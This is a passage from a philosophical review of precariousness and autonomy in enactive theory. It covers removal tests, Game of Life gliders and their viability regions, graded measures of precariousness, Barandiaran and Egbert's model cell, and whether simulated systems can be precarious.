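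Suppose instead that she lists the heater's switching on and off and the regular rise and fall of the room's temperature. Each of these stops without the other, so the pair is closed and precarious, for the same reason as Nave's robot and ball. The system's boundary must now include the room. Maturana and Varela allowed for this in a passage Virgo quotes, saying that a machine with feedback through its environment is really part of a larger machine that includes the environment. But the boiler and the wiring would last without the loop however widely the observer draws the boundary, so Nave's objection applies here too.

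The last case is a patient with paralysed breathing muscles who depends on a ventilator. In a healthy person, the brainstem drives breathing, and breathing supplies the brainstem with oxygen. In this patient, the ventilator moves the air, just as the outside supply fed x in the model. The movement of air into the lungs would continue if the brainstem stopped, so it is not precarious. The patient's other processes are still precarious. If the heart stops, the ventilator keeps pumping air, but the tissues get no oxygen and die.

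Switching off the ventilator removes external support, so it would show how much the patient depends on the machine, which is a different kind of vulnerability from precariousness. By the strict test, the patient therefore has one fewer precarious process than a healthy person, even though the patient is in more danger.

The result for the patient could also depend on how long the test lasts. A heart can beat for some minutes after breathing stops, so an observer who watched for only one minute would miss its dependence on oxygen. The result could also depend on where the network's boundary is drawn. Hospital staff keep the ventilator running because the patient is alive, so a wide enough network might include an arrow from the patient through the staff to the machine. But if nobody touched the ventilator after the patient died, it would keep pumping. Whether the ventilator counts as precarious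 depends on whether the staff's decision to switch it off is part of the network or an outside intervention, and Di Paolo and Thompson's procedure does not settle this.

### Whether the verdict is arbitrary

If an observer can change whether a system counts as precarious by redrawing her diagram, precariousness may seem to be a fact about her rather than the system. This would also affect theories that build on closure. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), for instance, define biological functions by their place in a closed organisation, and argue that this gives a non-arbitrary account of the norms that functions are supposed to obey. If closure depended on how the observer described the system, those norms might too.

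Enactive theorists reply that observers choose which processes to study but not whether those processes form a closed loop. Di Paolo and Thompson add that even if an observer later discovers a larger network, the first loop will remain closed until some of its processes stop. They contrast this with rivers and galaxies, whose boundaries we usually set by convention.

This is a good answer to the worry about leaving processes out. It also fits the cases in which a change of level makes no difference. Montévil and Mossio observe that blood vessels channel the blood whether we describe them as a smooth tube or as many cells arranged in a tube. They think this is generally true of changes of level, though they allow for exceptions.

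Merging processes is harder to deal with. Brown and Vittadello consider a small set of chemical reactions in which reaction 1 enables reaction 2 and reaction 2 enables reaction 3. No reaction enables an earlier one, so there is no cycle. But if the observer treats reactions 1 and 3 as a single process, that process both enables reaction 2 and depends on it, which creates a cycle. Brown and Vittadello accept that closure is partly a matter of perspective, and they consider this an advantage because comparing the diagrams with and without the merger can suggest what to investigate next.

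An observer who wants to avoid creating loops by merging reactions can use a stricter standard than the paper does. The paper's mathematics includes a way of matching a coarse diagram to a finer one so that every cycle in the coarse diagram corresponds to a cycle in the finer one. The merged reactions fail this requirement because the finer diagram has no cycles. The removal test also reveals the problem, since reaction 1, which is half of the supposed single process, continues when reaction 2 is removed.

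The enactive reply does not settle how long to watch, because two people can agree on every process and still choose different times. In the two-process model, reconnecting the processes no longer saves them after 1.39 hours, and the observer could discover this limit by experiment without knowing the equations. She could then count a process as having run down when restoring the network's support would no longer revive it. This is a suggestion based on the model, not a published criterion, and it works only for networks that have a point of no return. For a network that recovers whenever someone reconnects it, she would have to report how fast each process declines and leave the cut-off open.

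Even so, a verdict can depend on a choice without being arbitrary. Whether a bridge is safe depends on the load, but once an engineer has specified the load, the answer depends on the bridge. Similarly, "the flame is precarious" is incomplete until the observer has specified the processes, the surroundings and the period of time. The verdict would become arbitrary if she made these choices after seeing the result, and López-Díaz and Gershenson's requirement that she declare her target at the start helps to prevent this. It is not a complete safeguard, because an observer of the thermostat can state either list of processes in advance and get a definite answer. The two answers don't contradict each other, since one is about sensing and warmth and the other is about switching and changes of temperature. But neither list is the correct one for the thermostat as such, and the same may be true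 of other systems that people describe at several levels.

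## Three kinds of fragility in a simple computer world

The Game of Life, a computer world that the mathematician John Conway invented, leaves an observer less room than a thermostat does to choose which processes to list, because one short rule governs everything in it. The world is a grid of squares, each on or off. (The usual word is "cells", but "squares" avoids confusion with biological cells.) At every tick, all the squares update at once, depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rule in three parts:

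- An on-square with two or three on-neighbours stays on.
- An on-square with fewer than two or more than three turns off.
- An off-square with exactly three on-neighbours turns on.

A glider is a group of five on-squares that takes one of two basic forms. As *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) describes, the same form returns after four ticks in a new position, and gliders often arise from a small random scatter of on-squares. Here is one glider at two successive ticks:

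```
. # .        . . .
. . #        # . #
# # #        . # #
. . .        . # .
```

Three on-squares stay on, two turn off and two others turn on. The pattern moves across the grid by repeatedly re-forming in different squares.

Beer and Di Paolo use the glider to illustrate three kinds of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic.

### Three ways to fail

Systemic fragility means that the whole system can cease to exist. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul linked this to emergence in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024). A system can be precarious as a whole only if its identity arises from some underlying layer and the system can decay back into that layer.

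Adding a single on-square can destroy a glider. Suppose we put one below the middle of the bottom row in the left-hand picture, leaving a gap of one empty square. The square in the gap would have turned on, because it had three on-neighbours. It now has four, so it stays off, and the squares on either side of it turn on instead. The grid is still there and still follows the rule, but the six resulting on-squares do not form a glider.

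Processual fragility is most naturally read as the condition in Di Paolo's definition, that each process making up the system would stop or run down without the network. An on-square with no on-neighbours turns off at the next tick, so none of the glider's on-squares could stay on alone.

Removing too little can give a different result. If an observer deletes only the upper two on-squares in the left-hand picture, the remaining row of three flips between horizontal and vertical forever, and its middle square stays on. The glider is gone, but the middle square still has support from its neighbours, which now belong to a different closed network.

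Off-squares raise another difficulty. A glider needs off-squares around it, but a square in an empty grid stays off without a glider, so a process defined as "this square stays off" does not depend on the glider. Beer and colleagues define a process more narrowly, as a particular arrangement of nine squares determining the next state of the middle one. Each arrangement in the glider includes at least one on-square, so in an otherwise empty grid none of them would occur without the glider.

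Thermodynamic fragility is most naturally understood as dependence on a flow of energy or matter. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) cites Ilya Prigogine's term "dissipative structure" for something that such a flow actively maintains, unlike an inert object that merely resists decay. A candle flame is an example. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* points out that a flame also helps keep itself burning by setting up convection that brings in oxygen.

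The standard Game of Life has no equivalent of this flow. A square uses up nothing by staying on, and a glider in an empty, endless grid travels forever without being supplied with anything. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) mentions thermodynamics as one feature that a more realistic model universe would have. So a glider under the standard rule can have the first two kinds of fragility without the third.

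Systemic fragility can also occur without processual fragility. Two pendulum clocks on a shared beam may tick in step. If the beam is cut, they may lose their common rhythm, though each clock keeps ticking. In a closed network, processual fragility cannot occur without systemic fragility, because a network whose processes have all stopped no longer exists. A candle flame has all three kinds of fragility.

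In living things, thermodynamic fragility helps explain processual fragility, since membranes and enzymes fall apart unless the cell uses energy and material to replace them. But *Pregnant Agencies* argues against treating decay as the main point, because every system far from equilibrium tends to decay. It claims that organisms are precarious because they must both produce themselves and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings, and too much of either would destroy the other.

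### What is built in and what emerges

Beer and Di Paolo argue that each type of fragility depends on which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which emerge from something else. Only emergent aspects can fail, and they can fall apart without upkeep. In the Game of Life, the grid, the two states and the rule are built in, so squares cannot go missing. Gliders are not part of the rule and exist only because of how squares affect one another, so they can break up.

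The invented model of two processes, x and y, that illustrated the removal test looks less fragile by this criterion. Both levels can fall to zero, which stops the activity, but the equations that make each process depend on the other still hold. Gaul makes the same point about models that consist of differential equations. Because the modeller specifies the organisation in advance, it cannot strictly disintegrate, so the modeller has to add a separate rule for when the system counts as dead.

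McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, find such rules throughout their field. In one simulation of *E. coli* exposed to antibiotics, a bacterium dies when a hole in its cell wall exceeds a critical size. They call a limit extrinsic if the modeller imposes it, as here, and intrinsic if it arises because the network that regenerates the system breaks down.

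The difference matters for real cells too. Biologists used to think that a cell was certain to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria, which supply much of its energy, became porous. More recent work shows that the cell can recover if enough mitochondria survive to prevent metabolic collapse and repopulate it. A model that set the limit at the porous membrane would classify some cells as dead when they could still recover.

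The update rule works out every square's state afresh at every tick, so even a square that is already on stays on only if its neighbours again meet the condition. In that sense the glider depends on continual renewal more completely than a living cell does. But the renewal uses up no material, and the rule never wears out.

The second is that only other patterns on the grid can destroy a glider. A cell can also fail from within, even in favorable surroundings, because it has to maintain the enzymes and membranes that carry out its reactions. Whether the glider is itself precarious or only simulates something precarious is a further question.

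*Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) observes that even the direction of time is built into the rule. A lone on-square vanishes, and nobody can work out from the empty grid where it was. This resembles physical decay, but it follows directly from the rule rather than from the behaviour of many particles.

### How the glider's network determines its limits

Beer and colleagues derived the limits of the glider's survival from its own organisation, which they say nobody had done before for any emergent individual. They treat the rule as a simple chemistry in which on-squares and off-squares are two kinds of molecule. Every process turns its middle square on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off. One process enables another when it produces one of the nine squares that the other uses at the next tick.

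They count the off-squares touching any of the five on-squares as the glider's boundary, because every outside influence on those on-squares has to pass through them. These 17 boundary squares bring the glider's total to 22. A boundary square's next state depends partly on squares outside the glider, whose states are not known in advance, so the derivation uses partial processes, in which some of the nine squares are marked "unknown". For example, an off-square with two known on-neighbours turns on if exactly one of its unknown neighbours is on, and otherwise stays off.

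Tracing every possibility produced a network of 352 processes and 5,912 dependency links, or about 17 links per process. There is one process for each of 22 squares in each of the glider's 16 configurations. Each of the glider's two forms can face in four directions and has a mirror image. Thirty-two of the processes receive links but send none, so they lie outside the closed network. They correspond to "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. The other 320 enable one another.

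The network lists only dependencies, but each process specifies how its nine squares are arranged. An algorithm can therefore recover all 16 configurations by joining arrangements that overlap. Replacing the many links between any two configurations with a single arrow then gives a chart of every transition that preserves the glider. In this chart, the surroundings that trigger these transitions are sorted into six classes. All other surroundings destroy the glider.

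*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) produced an identical chart by trying every possible disturbance instead of analysing the network. This agreement is strong evidence that the network contains all the information needed to tell which surroundings a glider can survive.

Beer and colleagues counted the possible configurations of the glider and the two layers of squares around it. They included the second layer because a moving glider moves into squares in the first, and the next states of those squares depend partly on the second. The glider has 22 squares and the layers have 24 and 32, for a total of 78. Each square can be on or off, so there are 2⁷⁸ possible configurations, or about 3 × 10²³.

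| What the configuration contains | Number of configurations |
|---|---:|
| A central glider that survives the next tick | 183,360,743,800,832 |
| A central glider that perishes at the next tick | 143,876,619,822,432,256 |
| No central glider | 302,231,310,843,676,727,443,456 |

The first two rows form the glider's viability region, which includes configurations where the glider still exists but is about to perish. They add up to 144,059,980,566,233,088, or about one in 2.1 million of all configurations. The first row is about 0.127% of this total, so about one in 786 configurations that contain a glider preserve it.

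The edge of this region consists of configurations in which the glider will perish at the next tick, so no glider can turn back from it. In an extrinsic model, a system can reach the modeller's limit and turn back. The variables that matter for the glider's survival also change from one transition to the next, and some of them belong to its surroundings.

The derivation still involves a choice by the observer. Beer and colleagues say that a glider has perished if anything disrupts its organisation, even briefly. Gaul gives an example with a block, a stable two-by-two group of on-squares. Outside squares cause two extra squares to turn on in the block's boundary, and at the next tick an ordinary block is there again. By the strict standard, the first block perished and another replaced it. If an immediate recovery counted as survival, the region would have a different edge and the numbers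 would change.

### Why 0.13% is not a survival probability

The figure weights every configuration equally, so on average 28 of the 56 squares around the glider are on. In a real run of the game, far fewer may be on.

Suppose that each surrounding square has an independent 1% chance of being on. The probability that all 56 are off is 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%. A glider always survives the next tick in empty surroundings, so its chance of survival is at least 57%. If each square has a 10% chance of being on, the surroundings are empty about 0.27% of the time, which alone is twice the share in the equal-weight count.

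The figure also covers only one tick. A glider in an empty grid always completes its four-tick cycle, but if the figure were a probability that applied anew at each tick, the glider's chance of doing so would be about one in 380 billion.

Successive ticks are not independent, because the glider changes its surroundings and they then affect it. Beer's *Bittorio revisited* (2019) works out which glider lives are possible in small grids when the glider and its surroundings constrain each other. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* follows the density of gliders over time from random starting positions and explains it by how gliders form, persist and break up. A survival probability would have to come from work of this kind, which accounts for how often gliders meet each sort of surroundings.

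### Other automata and continuous space

Gaul's thesis shows that the method does not depend on the Game of Life's particular rule by extending the derivation to Larger than Life, a family of automata in which each square responds to a larger neighbourhood. A neighbourhood of radius r contains (2r + 1)² squares, including the middle one. Each rule sets one range of densities at which an off-square turns on and another at which an on-square stays on.

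The Game of Life is the case r = 1. An off-square turns on when three of the nine squares are on, and an on-square stays on when three or four are on, counting itself. In Bosco's rule, r is 5 and the neighbourhood has 121 squares. An off-square turns on when 34 to 45 are on, and an on-square stays on when 34 to 58 are on. This rule supports "bugs", moving patterns similar to gliders but larger.

Gaul derives networks, charts of survivable transitions and viability regions for several of these patterns. The patterns differ in how many kinds of interaction they can survive. A glider can survive several, but a block can survive only one, and any other destroys its organisation.

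The thesis then turns to RealLife, the limit that these automata approach as the neighbourhood grows. In RealLife, space is continuous but time still advances in ticks. Beer and colleagues had written that it was unclear what should replace a network of separate processes in continuous space. Gaul uses a graphon, a mathematical object describing the limit of ever larger networks. The thesis gives evidence that the networks converge to this limit but no complete proof. It also does the derivation in reverse, starting from a network and finding rules under which it could exist.

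This extends the study of systemic fragility more than the study of the other two kinds. Gaul calls the patterns precarious because they can disintegrate when the squares around them are not all off, which is a claim about the whole pattern. The update rule is still built in, and maintaining a pattern still uses up nothing. McShaffrey and colleagues suggest moving on to models in which cell-like structures form through chemical reactions and diffusion, though they think researchers cannot yet analyse such models in this way.

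### Gaul's objection to adaptivity

Gaul also disputes the usual enactive account of adaptivity, which holds that a system turns back as it nears its limits. *Pregnant Agencies*, for example, describes a living being as recognising when it approaches the boundaries of its zone of viability. Gaul argues that this account fails for systems whose limits arise intrinsically.

One problem is that the system may lack the information it needs. Suppose three on-squares lie in a row directly below the left-hand glider, with two empty rows between. The first layer around the glider is all off, as it would be in an empty grid. But at the next tick, the square above the middle of that row turns on, inside what should have been the glider's new boundary, and the glider is destroyed. The glider could not have responded differently, because the only sign of danger was in the second layer, which cannot affect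 it until a tick later.

The other problem is that the viability region already reflects everything the system can do. If a response would save the glider, its configuration was never at the edge of the region, and if no response would, there is nothing to regulate. In Gaul's view, people can describe a system as changing a fatal course into a safe one only if they leave out some regulating part when they work out the limits, then bring it back as what keeps the system within them. Gaul accepts that this division can be useful, but objects to treating the limits of the remaining part as those of the whole system.

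Gaul concludes that "adaptive" describes behaviour that avoids what an observer judges would otherwise be fatal. A bacterium can still treat a shortage of food as bad, in the sense of avoiding it, but not by measuring its distance from death. Gaul adds that this distance could only mean how long the system will in fact last.

The argument from missing information works against the idea that an adaptive system must detect its own limits, but it is weaker against a less demanding version of adaptivity. Beer and colleagues cite earlier work in which systems survive by responding to a substitute, as a bacterium might respond to sugar, though they say such behaviour may be more fragile. Gaul replies that only an observer connects the substitute with survival, but whether the bacterium needs sugar to survive does not depend on anyone noticing.

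The second argument seems too broad. It would also imply that brakes never prevent a collision, because the car was always going to brake. We say that brakes prevented a collision when the car would have crashed without them. An enactivist could likewise understand adaptivity by comparing what happens to a system with and without its regulating mechanism. This reply is an inference from Di Paolo's definition, not a reported position, but the removal test relies on the same kind of comparison. To defend adaptivity this way, enactivists would have to say which part of the system regulates it. The glider has no obvious part that does this, so it is a poor model for deciding whether cells regulate themselves in this sense.

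## Whether precariousness comes in degrees, and how to measure it

A glider in the Game of Life either survives the next tick or perishes. Di Paolo and Thompson's definition of a precarious process is also all-or-nothing, so a process cannot be slightly precarious. But enactive writers also compare living things by how precarious they are, as Jonas did with earlier and later forms of life. Either these comparisons are imprecise, or precariousness has degrees that the definition leaves out.

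### The case on each side

Di Paolo and Thompson have a reason to want precariousness to be a yes-or-no property. They distinguish cognitive systems from non-cognitive ones by autonomy, which consists of closure and precariousness. Closure depends on whether the arrows are there, so it has no degrees. If precariousness had degrees, an observer could rank systems by autonomy but would need a further reason to say where autonomy begins. A yes-or-no property also keeps the removal test simple, since the observer only has to see whether the process has stopped.

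The case for degrees starts from a concession by enactive theorists that every material process is precarious if we wait long enough. If whether a process counts as precarious depends on how long we watch it, it is simpler to say how long it lasts. Outside support can also be partial. It may keep a reaction going without its cell at half its usual speed or at a hundredth of it, and the definition doesn't say how much the reaction must slow down to count as precarious.

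A phrase from the same chapter suggests that both sides are partly right. Di Paolo and Thompson describe precariousness as "insufficient permanence", meaning that nothing about the process lasts well enough to sustain the system once its closed organisation has gone. Permanence comes in degrees, but a process either lasts long enough to sustain the system or it doesn't. If this inference from the phrase is right, the definition sets a threshold on a graded scale, and anyone who calls a process precarious should be able to say how long it would have had to last to count as durable.

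### Five things that "more precarious" can mean

People who call one system more precarious than another may be making any of at least five comparisons. The rules below are a proposal that builds on the removal test, not published measures.

- **Speed of decline.** The rate is 1/τ, where τ is the time scale on which a process decays without the network. In the two-process model, this rate is d.
- **Share of processes that would stop.** The observer divides the number that stop without the network by the total number.
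- **Outside support.** She takes the level that outside support alone would maintain and divides it by the lowest level that counts as the process continuing. If the result is 1 or more, the process isn't precarious.
- **Margin.** This is the present level minus the level at the tipping point, below which the network cannot recover.
- **Ease of repair.** This is the smallest boost that would let a collapsed network recover. The larger the boost, the harder the damage is to reverse.

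Two versions of the two-process model show how these can disagree. In both, a process counts as continuing while its level is at least 0.5. The fast network has d = 1 per hour and no outside supply, and both its levels are at their normal resting value of 2. The slow network has d = 0.1 per hour and an outside supply of 0.01 per hour to each process, but an accident has lowered both its levels to 0.6. The supply lowers the slow network's tipping point from 0.5 to about 0.27 and raises the level at which its processes settle after a collapse from 0 to about 0.17.

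| Quantity | Fast network | Slow network | More precarious by this measure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Speed of decline | 1 per hour | 0.1 per hour | Fast |
| Share that would stop | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Neither |
| Outside support | 0 | 0.2 | Fast |
| Margin | 1.5 | 0.33 | Slow |
| Boost needed for repair | 0.5 | 0.10 | Fast |

The slow network is much closer to its tipping point but approaches it more slowly, so the margin alone would wrongly suggest that the slow network passes its tipping point first. If an observer cuts the links between the processes and leaves the supply on, the slow network takes about 10.7 hours to pass its tipping point, while the fast network takes 1.39 hours.

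The share of processes that would stop without the network's support is 100% in every network that fully meets the definition, so it cannot distinguish between them. It is more useful for systems that fall short, such as the patient on a ventilator, but it still depends on how the observer divides the system into processes. If she splits one durable process into ten, the share falls although nothing in the system has changed.

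Outside support, which keeps a process going while the network is missing, is also easy to confuse with ease of repair, which is how easily the network can be brought back afterwards. An engineer who can restore a program from a backup makes damage easier to reverse but doesn't slow the decline that caused it.

A single score would require deciding how much each quantity counts, which depends on what the score is for. A doctor deciding whom to treat first needs to know the margin and the speed, but a philosopher asking whether a system depends on its own activity needs to know about outside support and can ignore the margin.

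Di Paolo and Thompson doubt such numbers more generally. They accept that a modeller can represent precariousness in part, for example with a decay function, but argue that in a truly autonomous system, whatever makes the function hold would itself be precarious. In a cell, for instance, the rate at which a membrane leaks depends on proteins that the cell must keep replacing. A measured rate is still informative, but it describes one process under the assumption that others are maintained.

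### Measuring how close a cell is to death

Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran, who build computer models of simple life, set out to quantify precariousness, as the title of their conference paper *Quantifying normative behaviour and precariousness in adaptive agency* (2011) indicates. The measure they developed in a later article, *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013), is closest to the margin.

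Barandiaran and Egbert were dissatisfied with models in which an organism dies as soon as it crosses a boundary around the safe conditions. Such models can't represent a failure from which the organism can still recover. They also leave vague what Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity means by a state "sufficiently close" to the boundary, and the modeller had often set the boundary by hand. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted boundaries that followed from the organism's chemistry, and a measure of how badly the organism was doing before it died.

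Their model cell contains a catalyst, A, that makes more of itself from food, F. Two units of A and one of F become three units of A. This reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily breaks down into waste. Writing [A] and [F] for the concentrations, they have:

d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

The three terms stand for the backward reaction, the forward reaction and the breakdown, with k_b = 0.45 and the other two constants equal to 1. If food stays at 1.4, gains and losses balance when A is 0, about 1.76 or 7.57. A cell that starts above 1.76 settles at 7.57, and one that starts below 1.76 falls to 0. If food stays below about 1.09, the cell dies however much A it starts with.

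These results divide the possible states of a living cell into three regions:

- In the viable region, the cell stays alive if the food supply doesn't change.
- In the precarious region, it will die if the supply doesn't change but can recover if food increases soon enough.
- In the terminal region, it is still alive but past saving. The membrane may, for example, be unable to let food in fast enough.

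Barandiaran and Egbert's measure, which they call the normative field, applies within the precarious region. For each state there, it gives the smallest constant rate of increase in food that would save the cell in time. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, explains why they chose a rate. An organism that has gone without food for a while has to start eating more, slowly if starvation is far off and quickly if it is near, but it doesn't have to eat everything at once.

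The equation also gives a simpler measure of the shortfall, which is the level food would have to exceed immediately for the cell to recover. When food is at 1.4, a cell with [A] at 1.5 and a cell with [A] at 1.0 are both dying. The first would recover if food rose at once above about 1.56. The second is much worse off, because it would need more than 2.15.

Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell swim. In the first version, based on the bacterium *E. coli*, it swims straight while food is increasing and otherwise turns in a random direction. They also made it occasionally misjudge the change in food. In one of the three typical runs they describe, the cell died even though it was heading towards food by the end. In another, it started in the precarious region and recovered despite twice going the wrong way. In the third, it also survived.

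The second version removes chance from the cell's movement, so the cell always swims directly towards the richest spot, at a speed of 0.1x when it is a distance x away. The food concentration at that distance is 2e^(−x²). Cells now survive from a wider range of starting states than if they stayed still. Barandiaran and Egbert call the part of the precarious region from which swimming can save the cell "adaptive" and the rest "futile". The cell with [A] at 1.0 cannot recover anywhere in this world, because the food concentration never exceeds 2.

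In their terms, a cell's behaviour follows the norm if it changes the food supply in the direction the field requires. A cell can therefore follow the norm but change the food supply too slowly to survive. Barandiaran calls this subfunctional behaviour, to distinguish it from malfunction, where the change has the wrong direction or no consistent direction.

Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that the model has limits. A single self-feeding reaction is too simple to count as a biological individual. The cell also does what it must to survive, but it responds only to food and not to its own level of A, so it would swim the same way whether it was starving or full.

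Beer and colleagues mention the article alongside work in which the modeller imposes the limits of survival from outside. This comparison seems only partly fair. The line between the viable and precarious regions follows from the reactions, as Barandiaran and Egbert intended. But the edge of the terminal region depends on an added assumption about how fast food can increase, and the equation still holds after the cell has died.

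For most real systems, nobody has an equation this simple. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2018), in *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators*, therefore look for substitutes. They call these viability indicators, measurable quantities that rise and fall with a system's viability and so can be used to predict or influence whether the system lasts. Egbert and Pérez-Mercader use information theory to judge how good an indicator is. An observer could estimate the margin from such an indicator, but could not determine from it whether the system's processes depend on one another.

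### A starving bacterium and a well-fed one

In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, "precarious" describes a cell's current state, so the same cell can go from viable to precarious with no change in its chemistry. Di Paolo and Thompson use the word to describe how processes depend on a network, so by their definition a well-fed bacterium is just as precarious as a starving one.

The two usages rest on different thought experiments. Barandiaran and Egbert leave the network running, hold the food supply fixed and ask whether the cell will die. In the removal test, an observer takes away the network's support. A starving bacterium fails in both experiments, but a well-fed one fails only in the second. Conversely, a rock on a crumbling cliff edge is in danger without being precarious.

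According to the equation, the cell can be in no danger and still depend entirely on its own activity. When food is at 1.4 and the cell is resting at 7.57 units of A, it breaks down that same amount in each unit of time. The level stays constant only because production replaces all of it. If production stopped, about 37% of A would remain after one unit of time.

It is clearer to call the starving bacterium endangered and to keep "precarious" for the dependence it shares with the well-fed one. The margin then measures danger. Speed of decline and outside support are better measures of precariousness itself, though both vary with the surroundings.

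Barandiaran describes a case in which the distinction matters less. Suppose the cell bursts if it takes in too much food. If it bursts at a low enough level of A, no constant food supply is safe, because any fixed amount will eventually either starve the cell or burst it. With the constants in the 2013 article, this happens if the bursting point is below about 3.65, the lowest level at which the cell could otherwise settle. The cell can then survive only by alternating between eating too much and eating too little. Every state it can be in is precarious in Barandiaran's sense, so danger is a lasting feature of the system.

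Barandiaran thinks this is closer to real life than a model with a safe region, because all known organisms regulate themselves continuously. Barandiaran and Egbert had already suggested that a state that looks viable at one level of description may be precarious at a more detailed one. For example, a resting person seems safe only if we assume that the heart will keep adjusting its rate. The more of this regulation an observer counts as part of the network, the more often the two thought experiments will have the same result.

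### Whether a life could be too safe

If precariousness comes in degrees, a living thing might have too little of it. Stendera (2022), in *Beyond Disintegration*, considers this possibility by comparing enactivism with transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. The enactive philosopher Tom Froese had argued that the two conflict. In his view, organisms have concerns because they might fail to survive, so trying to defeat death works against what makes life meaningful.

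Stendera offers transhumanists a reply to Froese's argument. Many of them want what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls amortality, in which a person doesn't age but can still die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise accepts that an enhanced being could be vulnerable and dependent. Such people would be less precarious, but still precarious, so Froese's argument would not obviously apply to them.

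Stendera thinks two tensions would remain. First, people make sense of the world together, and this might become harder if some people's lives were "much more or less precarious" than others'. Second, transhumanists treat limits as obstacles, whereas enactivists think some limits make thinking and caring possible. Stendera adds that enactivists need not praise hardship, because they are describing a condition of having a mind, not recommending that anyone suffer.

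The five quantities suggest that amortality would change precariousness less than this discussion implies. If a drug stopped ageing, the brain would still fail within minutes if the heart stopped, and the heart would still fail within minutes without oxygen. The speed of decline, the share of processes that would stop and the amount of outside support would all stay about the same. The person could expect to live longer, which is a change in mortality, but would be about as precarious as anyone else.

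Replacing organs with durable parts would make a bigger difference. An artificial heart that ran for decades on its own battery would keep pumping without the rest of the body, so its pumping would no longer be precarious. With each such replacement, fewer of the person's processes would depend on the others to continue. Stendera asks how much of the body we could replace with different materials before we changed its organisation, the set of relations that makes it the kind of system it is. On the enactive definition, the crucial replacement would be the one that left no closed loop of precarious processes.

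Froese's argument requires only that an organism could fail, however remote the possibility, so it doesn't show that any particular amount of precariousness is needed. An animal with a year's reserves of fat still needs food, but less urgently than one with a day's. The normative field would show this difference, since a small increase in feeding would be enough to save the animal with larger reserves. A very safe life might therefore include needs but little urgency. Stendera's worry about shared meaning still stands, but it concerns the gap between two lives and doesn't set a minimum amount of precariousness for either.

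### Whether a graded property can support a sharp line

Enactivists want to say that some systems have norms of their own and others do not. This division could still be sharp if precariousness is graded, because gradual changes can have sudden effects. In the model cell, a small drop in food below 1.09 removes the only state in which the cell could survive.

The two-process model also has sharp thresholds, but it has more than one. If the outside supply to both processes slowly increases, the collapsed state disappears when the supply to each passes about 0.105d. The network will then restart itself from any level as long as its links are intact. Both processes are still precarious, because neither can keep going alone until the supply reaches 0.5d, which is enough to keep each at 0.5 without the other.

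Neither of these is obviously the line between having norms and lacking them. The first depends on the equations and not on what the observer counts as continuing, but it concerns recovery after a collapse. The second concerns dependence, as the definition does, but it would move if the observer required a level of 0.6 instead of 0.5. An enactivist using either would have to explain why norms appear at that point.

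In work on malfunction, Barandiaran objects to Moreno and Mossio's view that a part either has a function or lacks one, with degrees only in how well it performs. Medical terms such as bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat, imply that a function can be partly fulfilled. This shows that an organism can meet its norms to a greater or lesser extent, but not that having norms is itself a matter of degree.

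An enactivist could say that any dependence on the network, however slight, is enough for norms. This draws a sharp line, but it means that almost every closed network made of matter has norms, including Nave's robot and ball. The alternative is to accept that norms come in degrees. A bacterium would then differ from a candle flame only in degree, and autonomy would no longer provide the firm contrast enactivists wanted between organisms and other things.

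A more promising answer is to draw the line with some other condition and treat precariousness as a graded requirement for meeting it. Di Paolo's adaptivity is one candidate. *The Challenge of Normativity* (*Adaptive Behavior*, published online in 2025) proposes another after examining three simple models, including Barandiaran and Egbert's. It holds that behaviour is normative only if a capacity to tell better from worse guides the organism as it acts. The model cell would not qualify, because its swimming does not depend on how close it is to death. A cell that swam differently when its level of A was low would come nearer to qualifying, although it would be no more precarious.

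## Whether a simulated system can be precarious

The model cell that Barandiaran and Egbert built can starve, but only in simulation, and nothing physical decays when it does. Whether the simulation is precarious, or only represents something precarious, depends first on whether we mean the computer, which is a physical machine; the running program, which is something the machine does; or the creature that the program describes. The main published arguments are about different ones of these, so they conflict less than they seem to.

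### The computer, the program and the creature

The removal test gives a different result for each of the three. These results are reasoning from the definition, not published findings.

Suppose a laptop is running the two-process model, with x and y both at 2. The laptop's circuits and wiring do not depend on its activity to exist. They remain when the battery runs out, and the laptop works again once someone charges it. Some of its activities form loops. If the processor controls the fan and would overheat without it, each keeps the other going, and the pair is precarious in the same limited way as Nave's robot and ball. But the simulation plays no part in this loop, which would be the same if the laptop were running a spreadsheet.

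The running program consists of the processor reading instructions and numbers from memory, acting on them and writing back the results. In most computers, the main memory holds each binary digit as a tiny electric charge. The charges leak, so a refresh circuit rewrites them all, usually at least once every 64 milliseconds. The program therefore depends on charges that would leak away without upkeep, but the refresh circuit does that upkeep and preserves the memory just as well after the program has crashed. Because this support is external to the program, the stored instructions are not precarious.

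A different design would reverse this result. Reading a row of this kind of memory also restores its charge, so an engineer could switch off the refresh circuit and write a program that reads through all of its own memory often enough to keep it charged. The program would then maintain the charges it needs to keep running. Each would soon fail without the other, even with the power on, so this program would be precarious. It would also come closer than the robot to Nave's description of an organism, because its activity would maintain part of what carries it out, though the silicon would still last without the program.

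The creature is the pair of processes x and y. An observer applies the removal test by editing the program so that neither level feeds the other. Both levels then fall below the tipping point, so both processes are precarious inside the simulation.

Yet the levels fall only because the program subtracts a little from them at every step. If the observer pauses the program, the decline stops. If she deletes the subtraction, x stays at 2 without help from y. A cell's membrane falls apart unless something repairs it, whereas in the simulation the computer has to carry out both the decline and the repair.

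### Di Paolo and Thompson's argument

Di Paolo and Thompson have an argument for why a difference like this matters. They are not hostile to simulations, and they make the argument while introducing computer models of bacteria that they find useful. It has four steps:

1. A model is not a realisation. It shares some properties with its target, chosen for a purpose. A model of an autonomous system is not itself autonomous, just as a fluid-dynamics model of a river is not a river.
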